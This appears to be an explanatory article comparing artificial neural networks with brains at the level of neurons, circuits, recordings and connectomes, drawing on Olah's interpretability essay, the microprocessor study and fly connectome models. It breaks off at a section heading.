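# Artificial neural networks and the human brain compared at the level of neurons and circuits

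## Neurons, artificial units and how their likeness can be tested

An artificial neural network is a mathematical model made of many simple elements, called units, which pass numbers to one another through connections of adjustable strength. Such networks recognise images, translate text and, as large language models, answer questions. The idea came from the brain, in which nerve cells, or neurons, send electrical signals to one another. Neuroscientists now train artificial networks on tasks that animals perform and use them as models of brain areas. Yang and Wang (2020) explain this practice from the basics in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) urge researchers who study how artificial networks work internally to use neuroscientists' methods. Both groups continue to find likenesses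 between artificial networks and brains. How much a likeness matters depends on exactly what is alike, and working that out requires some anatomy and arithmetic.

### The neuron and the unit

A neuron collects most of its input through dendrites, fibres that branch out from the cell body. Its output leaves along a single fibre, the axon, which in humans can be a metre long. The cell maintains a voltage of a little under a tenth of a volt across its membrane. Incoming signals push this voltage up or down, and if it passes a threshold, the neuron fires a spike (an action potential), a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the contacts with other cells, where it usually triggers the release of a chemical that acts on the next neuron. Excitatory synapses bring the receiving neuron closer to its threshold, and inhibitory synapses take it further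 away. A neuron typically receives input through many synapses of both kinds, so whether it fires depends on their combined effect.

An artificial unit keeps the summing and drops nearly everything else. Its formula is

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights (one per input), and w·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The number b, the bias, shifts the total. The activation function f then bends it, and a common choice is the rectified linear unit, which leaves positive totals alone and turns negative ones into zero. Take inputs of 1, 0.5 and 2, weights of 0.8, −1 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.2. The total is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the unit outputs 0.7. Raise the middle input from 0.5 to 2 and the total falls to −0.8, so the output is 0.

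Positive weights act roughly like excitatory synapses, negative weights act roughly like inhibitory ones, and the bias sets how easily the unit becomes active. The output is a number, called the activation, which modellers usually treat as a firing rate. The unit does not produce spikes and has no counterpart to the computation that dendrites do on their own. It can also excite some of its targets and inhibit others, whereas most neurons do only one or the other. Yang and Wang show how to impose this restriction on a model.

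Training starts with random weights and runs the network on many examples. A "loss" measures how far each output is from the desired one. The backpropagation algorithm computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, and gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in that direction.

### Three kinds of network

Convolutional networks process images by passing a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the whole picture. The same weights apply at every position, so the output is a map of where one pattern occurs. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest activation in each small neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to the pattern's exact position. After several rounds of filtering and pooling, units in the deep layers receive input from large parts of the image and respond to complicated patterns (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a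 Model of the Visual System*).

Recurrent networks process inputs that change over time. Each unit receives the current input and the whole network's activations from the previous time step: r(t) = f(W r(t−1) + V x(t) + b). W holds the weights for this loop, which gives the network a memory, and V holds the weights for the input. Neuroscientists like these networks because they can train them on the same tasks that laboratory monkeys perform, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is drifting.

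Transformers are the design behind large language models. The network cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. "Attention" blocks then update each list with information from earlier tokens, weighted by relevance. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "bat", which at first may carry features of both the animal and the sports gear and can lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The network is trained to predict the next token. Unlike a recurrent network, a transformer can process a whole document at once during training, which made very large training sets practical.

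The three designs draw on biology to different degrees. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a model neuron that, in the form used in *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), outputs 1 if its summed input exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. This is the formula above with a step function for f. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later recorded from the visual cortex of cats, in experiments that *Brain-inspired algorithms for processing of visual data* (2021) dates to 1959. They found "simple cells" that respond to a bar of one orientation at one place, and "complex cells" that tolerate small shifts of the bar. They concluded that each complex cell probably sums the output of several simple cells. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a working model of this scheme, the neocognitron, with alternating layers of the two cell types. By 1989 a small convolutional network trained by backpropagation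 was reading handwritten digits, and in 2012 an eight-layer one, AlexNet, far outdid its rivals at sorting photographs into a thousand categories. Computer vision then moved away from neuroscience. Its researchers now vary their designs to raise benchmark scores, and Lindsay remarks that "correspondence with biology is not a driving factor" for them.

### Terms for describing what a unit or neuron does

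Tuning is the way a response varies with the stimulus. A simple cell's tuning curve plots its firing against the angle of a bar and peaks at the cell's preferred orientation. The receptive field is the part of the input where a stimulus can change the response. In vision, it is a patch of the visual field. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as an edge or a face, whether in one unit or in a pattern across many. A circuit is a set of connected features, units or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Ablation means switching off part of the system to see what changes.

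The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach, given that a neuron's response varies when the same stimulus is repeated. Suppose a neuron fires 10 spikes when an animal first sees a picture and 14 when it sees the same picture again. A model whose only input is the picture has to predict the same number both times, so it cannot be right about both. If the ceiling for a set of recordings is a correlation of 0.8, a model that reaches 0.6 has achieved three quarters of the attainable maximum, and its score should be judged against 0.8 rather than a perfect 1.

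### Low-level study

Low-level study here means trying to explain what a network or a brain does through its units or neurons, the weights or synapses between them, and the circuits these form. The more familiar way to compare people with machines is to give both the same test and compare their scores or errors. The usual terms for this difference come from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing system. These levels are illustrated by He and colleagues with a cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does, which is add, and why. The algorithmic level covers the representation and the procedure, such as decimal digits added from the right with a carry. The implementation level covers the physical parts, which may be cogs or transistors.

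Comparing test scores compares systems at the computational level. Two cash registers that both print 101 for 89 + 12 agree at this level, but their receipts don't show whether one of them calculates in binary. At the implementation level, engineers know an artificial network's chips and program completely, yet Keller and Eisenmann point out that many behaviours of language models surprise the people who built them. How billions of automatically adjusted weights produce a particular behaviour remains unexplained, and low-level study examines the weights and units to find out.

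It can be shown mathematically that networks with identical outputs can differ in their internal activity. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses a network simple enough to solve on paper, with two layers of weights and no activation function. Its output is W₂W₁x, where the matrix W₁ turns the input x into a pattern over the middle ("hidden") units and W₂ turns that pattern into the output. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because the Qs cancel, but changes the pattern over the hidden units. A simple choice of Q doubles the weights going into the hidden units and halves those going out. The researchers also picked weights for which the hidden patterns, when plotted, formed the shape of an elephant, with no loss of accuracy on the task.

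This freedom has a limit. When Braun and colleagues required the network to withstand random noise in its weights, it had to use representations that reflect the structure of the task. Noise in the inputs did not have this effect. If synapses are similarly noisy, brains may have less freedom than the algebra allows, though that is a guess from very small networks.

Low-level study also has limits, because a circuit is hard to recognise without some idea of what it is for. He and colleagues note that a complete map of the neurons and connections of the worm *C. elegans* did not by itself explain the worm's behaviour. They also cite Marr's remark that someone curious about flight should begin with aerodynamics rather than feathers.

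### Four levels of match

A claim that a network "works like" a brain area can mean at least four different things.

1. The same responses: a unit and a neuron both respond most to a bar tilted at 45 degrees.
2. The same population code: pictures that evoke similar activity patterns across many neurons also evoke similar patterns across many units.
3. The same causal role: ablating the corresponding part in each system spoils the recognition of faces and spares that of other objects.
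4. The same wiring-level mechanism: in both systems, tuning to a tilted bar arises because the element adds up inputs with round receptive fields that lie along a line.

This ordering is a working convention for the cases that follow, not an established scale in either field. It runs from the easiest claims to support to the hardest, and a match on one line does not imply a match on the next.

Searching through thousands of artificial units for ones that respond like particular neurons reveals little about whether the two populations respond alike. For example, one network might have 90 units tuned to orientation and 10 tuned to colour, and another might have the numbers reversed. Every unit in either network would have an exact match in the other, yet two bars of the same colour and different tilt would produce very different overall patterns in the first network and nearly the same pattern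 in the second. Even on single properties, results are mixed. Lindsay reports that convolutional networks resemble visual neurons in how sparsely they respond and in their tuning to size, but differ in tuning to orientation and in selectivity for objects.

To compare population codes, researchers often use representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each system, they measure how much the activity patterns differ between every pair of stimuli, then correlate the two sets of differences. Another similarity score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), and some groups instead fit a linear regression that predicts the neurons' activity from that of the units. These measures often give conflicting results for the same systems, according to *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025), so whether two systems have "the same population code"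 depends on the measure used.

Networks can also score as highly similar when their units are organised very differently. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, trained small convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. For some networks, they added a loss term that pushed hidden units to specialise on single digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5 per cent. Compared with the ordinary networks, the specialised ones scored 0.961 on RSA and 0.976 on CKA, which was not statistically different from the scores of ordinary networks compared with each other. A measure of how the units were organised fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The specialised networks processed different digits through more clearly separated sets of units, and they did somewhat worse on heavily blurred digits (28 per cent correct against 32). The population codes matched despite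 differences in the tuning of individual units, so the four levels do not form a neat ladder.

Bertram and colleagues inferred the routes from gradients and did not claim to have identified causal circuits. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a more direct test on Pythia, a family of language models. The experimenters first fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's, and accepted the map if either its predictions or the CKA score passed 0.5. This criterion accepted 12 of 20 null cases, in which there was no true correspondence. CKA does not depend on the map, so scrambling the map with a random rotation left the score unchanged. The experimenters then disturbed one model's activations, carried the disturbance through the map into the other model, and compared how the two outputs changed. This test rejected every null case they tried and accepted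 the real correspondence in all four setups. Four setups is a small sample, but the reason CKA failed is not specific to them.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) proves that similarity between representations does limit how far the interpretations of two circuits can differ. But the proof assumes that the link between each representation and its circuit is already known, and with brain recordings that link is usually in doubt.

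In brains, too, a neuron's activity may not reveal its causal role. Neurons in a monkey's lateral intraparietal area (LIP) build up activity while the animal gathers evidence about drifting dots, which suggests that the decision forms there. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites an experiment in which silencing these neurons had no effect on such decisions. However, *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* reports that silencing parietal cortex does impair decisions and that the brain then compensates. If removing or silencing a part has no effect, the part may have no role, or other parts may have taken over before anyone measured the effect.

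Finally, two circuits can share a causal role but be wired differently. The standard example is the pyloric circuit of crustaceans, a handful of neurons in which a pacemaker group drives several followers in a fixed rhythm. *Brain's Best Kept Secret* presents two models of this circuit that have the same firing pattern but entirely different synapses and ion channels (the pores that carry current across the membrane). In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, a collection of model circuits kept the pyloric rhythm in its usual order even though 7 of their 15 parameters varied across more than 94 per cent of their allowed range.

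Such circuits may stop behaving alike when disturbed. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* reports that under extreme temperatures, the pyloric rhythm breaks down differently from one animal to the next. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* describes a finer method, in which current injected into a network of oscillating neurons shifts their timing, and the size of the shifts reveals the strength of individual connections.

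## What can be recorded and changed in a network and in a brain

Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, works on interpretability, the study of how trained networks do what they do. His essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists six reasons why he finds his job easier than a neuroscientist's. He says he knows little neuroscience. Brain recordings have grown a great deal since then, so some of his comparisons need updating, but most of the gaps he describes are still wide.

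### Recording activity

A researcher can record the response of every unit in a network to as many inputs as they like, and Olah notes that people often work with responses to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and the units do not fatigue. A researcher who forgot to test a stimulus can test it later on exactly the same units.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports on 139 mice studied by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories that run one experiment in the same way. Each mouse turned a small wheel to move a pattern to the centre of a screen. Twelve laboratories inserted needle-like electrodes (Neuropixels probes) 699 times and covered 279 brain areas. The paper's headline figure is 621,733 neurons, but this includes signals that mix several cells. Strict quality checks left 75,708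 well-isolated neurons, an average of 108 per probe. Most sessions used two probes, so the experimenters usually recorded about 200 well-isolated neurons at once, and the map combines recordings from many animals. The mice saw only nine different displays: the pattern at one of four contrasts, on the left or the right, or no pattern at all. Towards the end of a session, they made more mistakes and reacted more slowly.

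Optical methods record far more cells at once. In calcium imaging, a microscope films neurons carrying a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, as happens when it fires. Light-beads microscopy, from Alipasha Vaziri's laboratory at Rockefeller University, splits a laser into 30 beams to film many depths almost simultaneously. According to The Transmitter's *‘Light beads’ method images activity across the mouse brain*, it records more than a million neurons in about 16 cubic millimetres of tissue, compared with 12,000 for earlier beam-splitting microscopes. But *Multiregion neuronal activity* notes that at that scale it takes only about two readings a second. A spike lasts around a thousandth of a second, so the film shows roughly which neurons were active in each half-second but not the order in which they fired.

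Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, used such recordings to find out how much a small sample of neurons misses. They divided the activity into dimensions, which are patterns of joint activity that combine in varying amounts. Sixteen dimensions related to the animals' behaviour accounted for half of the variation. The number of dimensions in the other half kept growing as the researchers added neurons, with no sign of levelling off. More than 90 per cent of the dimensions corresponded neither to spontaneous movements nor to sensory input, according to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, and Vaziri does not know what they are for. A modest sample of neurons may therefore be enough to follow what a mouse is doing, but it will miss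 most of these smaller patterns, whereas researchers can record every unit in an artificial network.

Other groups have recorded fewer neurons in exchange for other advantages. Hoffmann, Henninger and colleagues (2023), in *Blazed oblique plane microscopy reveals scale-invariant inference of brain-wide population activity*, recorded across the whole brain of an adult vertebrate at the resolution of single cells. Cherkkil, Viavattine and colleagues (2026), in *CortexCAM*, combined four miniature microscopes to film more than 9,000 neurons across the upper surface of the cortex while mice moved freely. *Multiregion neuronal activity* cites theoretical work suggesting that electrode arrays may one day record from most neurons in the cortex. Light-beads microscopy has less room to grow, because, as *Neurophotonic tools for microscopic measurements and manipulation* explains, it is already limited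 by how much laser light living tissue tolerates and how long the glow takes to fade.

### Reading the wiring

The weights of an artificial network list every connection between units, how strong it is, and whether it excites or inhibits. Researchers also know the formula that every unit follows. Olah writes that, in principle, this is everything they need to work out what the network does. He contrasts this with the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which, and says that even a complete one would not show whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much.

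In 1979 the biologist Francis Crick gave the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain, together with the firing of all its neurons, as an example of an impossible request. The MICrONS project has since come fairly close to meeting it, as Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) report in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*. The team filmed the activity of about 75,000 neurons in one mouse over 14 scans while it watched videos. They removed the tissue and cut it into almost 28,000 slices, working in shifts around the clock for 12 days in case the machine had to be stopped. Five electron microscopes took about six months to photograph the slices. Software identified more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses, and a manual check suggested it had missed about one synapse in nine.

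Software also sorted the neurons into excitatory and inhibitory types. Most neurons have the same kind of effect on all their targets, so a cell's type usually determines the sign of its connections. The strength of a connection is harder to determine, because the size of a synapse in the images gives only a rough estimate, far too imprecise to use in a formula.

The map is also far from finished. Automatic tracing handles dendrites well but often breaks thin axons into pieces that people have to join up. A full-time proofreader can make 400 to 600 such corrections in a week, and an axon needs between 100 and 1,000, so one axon takes one person between a day and two and a half weeks. The released data include 1,433 neurons with proofread axons, some of them still incomplete. One neuron that Bae and colleagues use as an example has 1,412 outgoing synapses, of which 1,053 lead to an identifiable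 cell and the rest to loose fragments. Only 365 reach a neuron whose activity the team had matched to the wiring, whereas in an artificial network every outgoing connection leads to a unit whose activity can be recorded.

### Fewer things to study

Olah thinks people underrate the benefit of weight sharing, the reuse of one set of weights in many places, as with the filters of a convolutional network. A filter applied at each position of a 112 by 112 grid gives 12,544 units that all do the same thing in different places, so a researcher who understands one understands the rest. Olah estimates that human V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, have about 1,000 distinct units, even on a generous definition of "early", which is few enough for a small team to look at every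 one.

The figure of 150 million counts every neuron in V1, including the many with similar tuning at different places in the visual field, while the figure of 1,000 counts all copies of a unit as one. According to Olah, weight sharing reduces the number of distinct units 10,000-fold or more in many networks. If each of the 1,000 units had 10,000 copies, the network would have about ten million in total, and V1 would have only 15 times as many neurons. The true number of copies is lower, because pooling shrinks the grid in deeper layers, but weight sharing accounts for most of the difference. Weight sharing still makes the network easier to study, because copies of a unit are identical by design, whereas neurons with similar tuning each have their own synapses, and researchers have to check how alike they are.

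### Making stimuli and making changes

A unit that responds strongly to photographs of dogs may be detecting a whole head, an ear, a patch of fur, or something that merely tends to appear in dog photographs. Researchers often cannot list the possibilities, so they cannot design an experiment to choose between them. Feature visualisation helps by producing an image that strongly activates the unit, without requiring such a list. The researcher starts with an image of random noise and computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the unit's activation. They then shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat the process many times. Anything that appears in the image is there because it made the unit more active. A complete dog's head with its eyes and ears in the right places means that the unit detects heads, while a lone eye suggests that it responds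 mainly to eyes. The image must be interpreted with some care, because researchers usually add constraints to stop it from turning into meaningless speckle, and these affect what it looks like.

Nobody has a formula that links a living neuron's firing to each pixel of an image. Some neuroscientists therefore train an artificial network, often called a digital twin, to predict the neuron's responses, and then optimise images on the twin. Olah doubts that this gives the same causal evidence, since an image may contain things that excite the twin's units but have no effect on the neuron. Experimenters can show the image to the animal and see whether the neuron fires, but that does not tell them which parts of the image mattered. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a twin trained on how more than 70,000 of the MICrONS mouse's neurons responded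 to natural videos. Researchers can still test new images on this twin, but they can no longer check the results in the original neurons, which have been cut into slices.

The main tool Olah discusses for changing activity in a living brain is optogenetics. Experimenters make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then use light to silence them or force them to fire, which shows whether those neurons contribute to a behaviour. In an artificial network, the equivalent experiment takes a line or two of code and is exact. A researcher can set one unit to zero, or to 0.7, leave everything else alone, and run the same input with and without the change. An animal is never in exactly the same state on two trials, so experimenters need many trials to distinguish the effect of the light from ordinary variation.

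Researchers can also change individual weights in a network, which is finer control than optogenetics offers in a brain. Olah gives three examples of edits to networks. Bau and colleagues (2018) ablated units in an image-generating network and made trees or windows disappear from its output. Hilton and colleagues (2020) ablated features in a game-playing network so that it no longer responded to one particular enemy but kept its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues (2021) rebuilt a large part of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model. This last edit is an especially demanding test of understanding, because a researcher who has misunderstood what the part does will probably write a replacement that does not work.

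### The same network in every laboratory

InceptionV1 is one fixed set of numbers, so everyone who studies it studies the same object. Olah and his colleagues all know that the unit labelled 4c:447 is a car detector, and when someone elsewhere finds an interesting unit, they can look at it themselves. Over time, researchers have built up a shared stock of thousands of such units, with many of the connections between them. Neuroscientists lose their neurons. Probes have to come out, animals die, and neurons change even while someone is recording from them. (Olah adds that he is also glad not to have to weigh the suffering of laboratory animals against the value of an experiment.)

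Public data have narrowed this gap. Anyone can download the recordings from the brain-wide map or follow an axon through the MICrONS volume in a web browser, so laboratories can now check one another's analysis of the same neurons. But they cannot run new experiments on those neurons, for example to measure the response to a picture of a hawk if the mouse was never shown one.

### Olah's keynote at Cosyne

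In 2026 Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. A neuroscientist in the audience summarized the talk from notes in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). According to this summary, Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, and that if researchers cannot figure out the models, they probably cannot figure out the brain either. He urged his listeners to help.

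Failure to explain language models would predict failure with brains only if the models are easier to explain in the ways that matter. Language models are easier to access, but they are not always smaller. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so failure to explain a model with millions of units would be weak evidence that the worm can't be explained. The argument is stronger for mammals. Barrett, Morcos and Macke, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, judge that biological networks are substantially more complex than deep artificial ones, and therefore harder to understand. Researchers have not yet succeeded in explaining the models, either. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

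The neuroscientist who wrote up the talk accepted most of this. Researchers can freeze a language model, reset it and run far more tests on it than on a mouse. The writer's objection concerned what the audience wanted. Ten years ago, neuroscience suited both people curious about intelligence in general and people curious about brains. Many of the first group have since moved to AI, where there is more money, and those who stayed tend to care about animals. The writer professes to be more interested in "worm intelligence than the superhuman variety". The talk seems to have been poorly received, and an openly antagonistic question drew applause. This doesn't weaken Olah's claims about access, but for someone who wants to know how a worm finds food, even a fully explained language model would provide only methods and hypotheses to test on worms.

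### Where the advantages shrink

Olah's list fits InceptionV1 better than it fits the most capable language models. The leading AI companies do not publish the weights of those models, so most outsiders can send in text and read the reply but cannot see an activation or change a weight. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers found a pattern of activity in their model Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and strengthened it. The public could briefly talk to the resulting model, which, according to *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, brought every conversation round to the bridge. People outside the company could see the effect of this edit but could not make a different one. They can edit openly released models such as Pythia, but those are not the systems that most people use.

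Weight sharing also helps less in a transformer, which applies the same weights to every token but gives each unit within a layer its own weights. A model with 100 layers of 50,000 units, about the size of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has five million distinct units. At ten minutes a unit, one person working full-time could study early InceptionV1 in about a month but would need more than 400 years for this model. Many of the units respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so the results would still be hard to list neatly. Storage is also a problem, because recording every activation at two bytes each takes ten megabytes per token, or ten terabytes for a text of a million tokens.

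On a coarser scale, brains may be easier to read than artificial networks, because their regions are stable across individuals. An anatomist can find the hippocampus or the primary visual cortex in any healthy mouse. The International Brain Laboratory could therefore assign each recording site to a region in a standard atlas and combine data from 139 animals into one map. The units in an artificial network's layer have no fixed places. If researchers train the same design twice from different random weights, unit 447 in one network has no particular relation to unit 447 in the other, so someone who knows one network well may have to search for the same parts again in the next. The search often succeeds, at least in vision. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah describes separate networks learning the same units with the same connections between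 them.

*The case for radical optimism about interpretability* defines a system as more interpretable the easier it is to understand its algorithms and to change its internal states with predictable effects on its behaviour. By that standard, stable brain regions help less than one might hope, because knowing where a region is does not reveal what it does. Angelaki and colleagues found activity related to upcoming movements almost everywhere in the mouse brain, along with widespread responses to reward. They also cite experiments in which silencing a region had little effect on behaviour, as with area LIP. SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* describes an analysis by Lorenzo Posani, Stefano Fusi and colleagues of more than 14,000 neurons in 43 cortical regions, using the same laboratory's data. They found clearly specialised neurons mainly in the primary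 sensory areas, while most neurons elsewhere responded to shifting combinations of sensation, movement and choice. The name "primary visual cortex" is therefore a fair guide to what the neurons there do, but in regions further from the senses, an atlas helps researchers place an electrode and does little more.

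## Two systems with known wiring: a microprocessor and a fly's brain

Full access to a network's units and weights helps only if researchers have methods for turning that data into an explanation. They can test these methods on a machine that engineers already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) did this with the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

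### Neuroscience on a chip

The Visual6502 team had removed the casing from several of these chips with hot sulfuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring of 3,510 transistors, the tiny switches that carry out the chip's computations. This wiring map is a complete connectome, and because every transistor follows a known rule, the team could turn it into a simulation that runs old video games. Jonas and Kording recorded every transistor while the simulated chip started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they used to represent three behaviours of an animal.

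Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it, and the decoded instruction switches on other parts, such as the registers (which each hold one byte) and the arithmetic unit. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this.

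To imitate brain lesions, Jonas and Kording jammed one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checked whether the game still drew its first frame. Jamming any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 others stopped two games, 186 stopped only one, and the rest made no difference. The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, not to circuits specific to Donkey Kong or any other game, and a different set of games would probably have produced a different list. A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for only one behaviour might conclude that they specialise in it, although the same result in the chip did not reflect specialisation.

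For the tuning analysis, they counted each switch from off to on as a spike and plotted every transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned, some with a single clean peak like that of a neuron in visual cortex. None of the five examples shown has a direct role in setting the pixel's brightness. The transistor's activity and the brightness probably both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

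The correlation analysis used a sample of 64 transistors. Most pairs had almost no correlation, yet many transistors switched at the same moment much more often than they would have if they were independent. Groups of neurons show the same combination of weak pairwise and strong collective correlation, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how the neurons interact. It is weak evidence, because a chip with very simple interactions produces the same pattern.

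Two other methods did somewhat better. Granger causality tests whether the past activity of one region helps to predict the future activity of another. It correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, where the chip keeps the results of its arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. In Donkey Kong it also wrongly reported communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently. Dimensionality reduction summarized the activity as six patterns, some of which followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important, but knowing about them doesn't explain how the chip adds two numbers.

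Jonas and Kording acknowledge that the chip differs from a brain in several ways. Brains are analogue, noisy and massively parallel, a neuron has vastly more inputs than a transistor, and a large mammalian brain has far more specialised parts than the chip. This last difference matters most, because lesion and tuning studies look for specialised parts and so might work better on a brain. Most of the other differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, because it has one type of transistor, no noise and few modules, and the experimenters had perfect access. The choice of behaviour made the test hard, because starting up a game involves many computations at once. Lesions might have revealed the adder if the chip had simply been repeating the same sum. Neuroscientists usually face the same difficulty, since they can rarely get an animal to perform just one computation.

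Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, proposes testing neuroscience methods on artificial neural networks, which are closer to the brain than the chip is. Their units compute weighted sums, work in parallel and get their weights from learning, yet experimenters can observe and change everything, as they can with the chip. The network does not have to work the way a brain does, because a good method should work on systems that solve a task differently, as two species might.

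The drawback is that nobody knows the correct explanation of the network in advance. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who already know the answer may steer their analysis towards it without noticing. Under the proposal, they would use a method to form a hypothesis about the network, then run the experiment that best tests it. This is a sensible way to catch a wrong explanation, but it is less good at showing how much an explanation leaves out, which was the main problem with the chip. Work on networks has already revealed a weakness in one tool, measuring how sharply a unit is tuned. Lindsay cites several studies in which sharpness was a poor guide to a unit's importance for the task, and sometimes units with sharper tuning went with worse performance.

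### A map of the fly's brain

The chip's wiring, plus a rule for each transistor, was enough to build a working copy. Biologists now have the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, but not the rules for its neurons. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) maps the brain of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. The map comes from the FlyWire project, in which software traced the neurons and people corrected its mistakes, as in the mouse project MICrONS. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett et al., 2025) maps a male's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord.

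Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list what such maps leave out. Connection strength is uncertain, as in the mouse map, and counting synapses is not enough to determine it. The map does not show how fast a neuron reacts, how easily it becomes active, or the state of the neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond, for example when an animal is hungry. It also records a single moment, although synapses change as the fly learns. Whether a connection excites or inhibits is partly guesswork, because software predicts from the images which transmitter a neuron releases, and Dorkenwald and colleagues then assume that acetylcholine excites while GABA and glutamate inhibit.

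A wiring map of one fly's brain may not match another fly's brain. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compares FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain. The strength of connections varied surprisingly between the two flies, but connections that had more than ten synapses, or that supplied over 1 per cent of a neuron's input, were usually present in both.

Researchers can sometimes work out what a neuron does from its wiring alone. Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, examined three types of Dm3 cell in the fly's optic lobe, the part of the brain behind the eye. Seung predicted from their connections that they respond to the orientation of edges. Kyllmann and Keesey report that recordings in living flies later confirmed the prediction.

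### Training the unknown parts

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, tried to fill in the missing properties by training a network. They used reconstructions older than FlyWire to piece together the wiring of 64 cell types involved in seeing motion. The fly's eye is made of repeating columns, so they copied this wiring across 721 of them. The resulting network had 45,669 units, each representing one neuron, and about 1.5 million connections.

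Each unit has a voltage V that changes according to

τ dV/dt = −V + V₀ + Σ s·α·n·max(Vⱼ, 0) + input

The sum runs over all the units j that connect to this one. For each, n is the number of synapses in the map, s is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of a single synapse. V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ sets how slowly the unit reacts. The "input" term is light and applies only to the photoreceptors. The researchers took n from the map and s from data on transmitters and receptors. They did not know τ, V₀ or α, but assumed that all cells of one type share the same τ and V₀, and that α is the same for every connection between a given pair of types. This left 734 unknown numbers, where there would have been over a million without the map.

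To find these numbers, the researchers used backpropagation to train the network on clips from *Sintel*, an animated film, to detect how each part of the picture was moving. A small second network read out the answer, but it received the units' activity from only one instant, so the fly model had to detect the motion. The researchers trained 50 models this way, all with the same wiring and task.

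The researchers trained the models without recordings from flies, so they could test them fairly against recordings from 26 published studies. Some neurons in the fly's eye respond to light getting brighter and others to light getting darker. Experiments had established which change 32 cell types respond to, and the median prediction of the ten best models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 cells detect the motion of dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them are not sensitive to direction. For one cell type, Tm4, the models predicted the opposite of the real response.

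Both the wiring and the training contributed to the accuracy of the predictions. Models with the real wiring but random values for the unknown numbers still predicted brightness preferences well, but they predicted preferences for the direction of motion poorly. Trained models given only which cell types connect, without the detailed wiring between individual cells, predicted the recordings poorly.

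Wiring and task together did not fully determine how the model cells responded. A T4c cell in a real fly prefers upward motion. The modelled T4c cell also preferred upward motion in one group of models, but it preferred downward motion in a second group and had no preference in a third. The average task error was 5.297 in the upward group and 5.316 in the downward group, a difference of less than half a per cent. In the downward group, two of the cell types that inhibit T4 had swapped their preferences for bright and dark. A recording from one T4c cell would be enough to rule out the downward group.

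Of the four levels of match, this is a match of responses, for individual cell types. The wiring also matches, but only because the researchers copied it.

### Tests of the fly models

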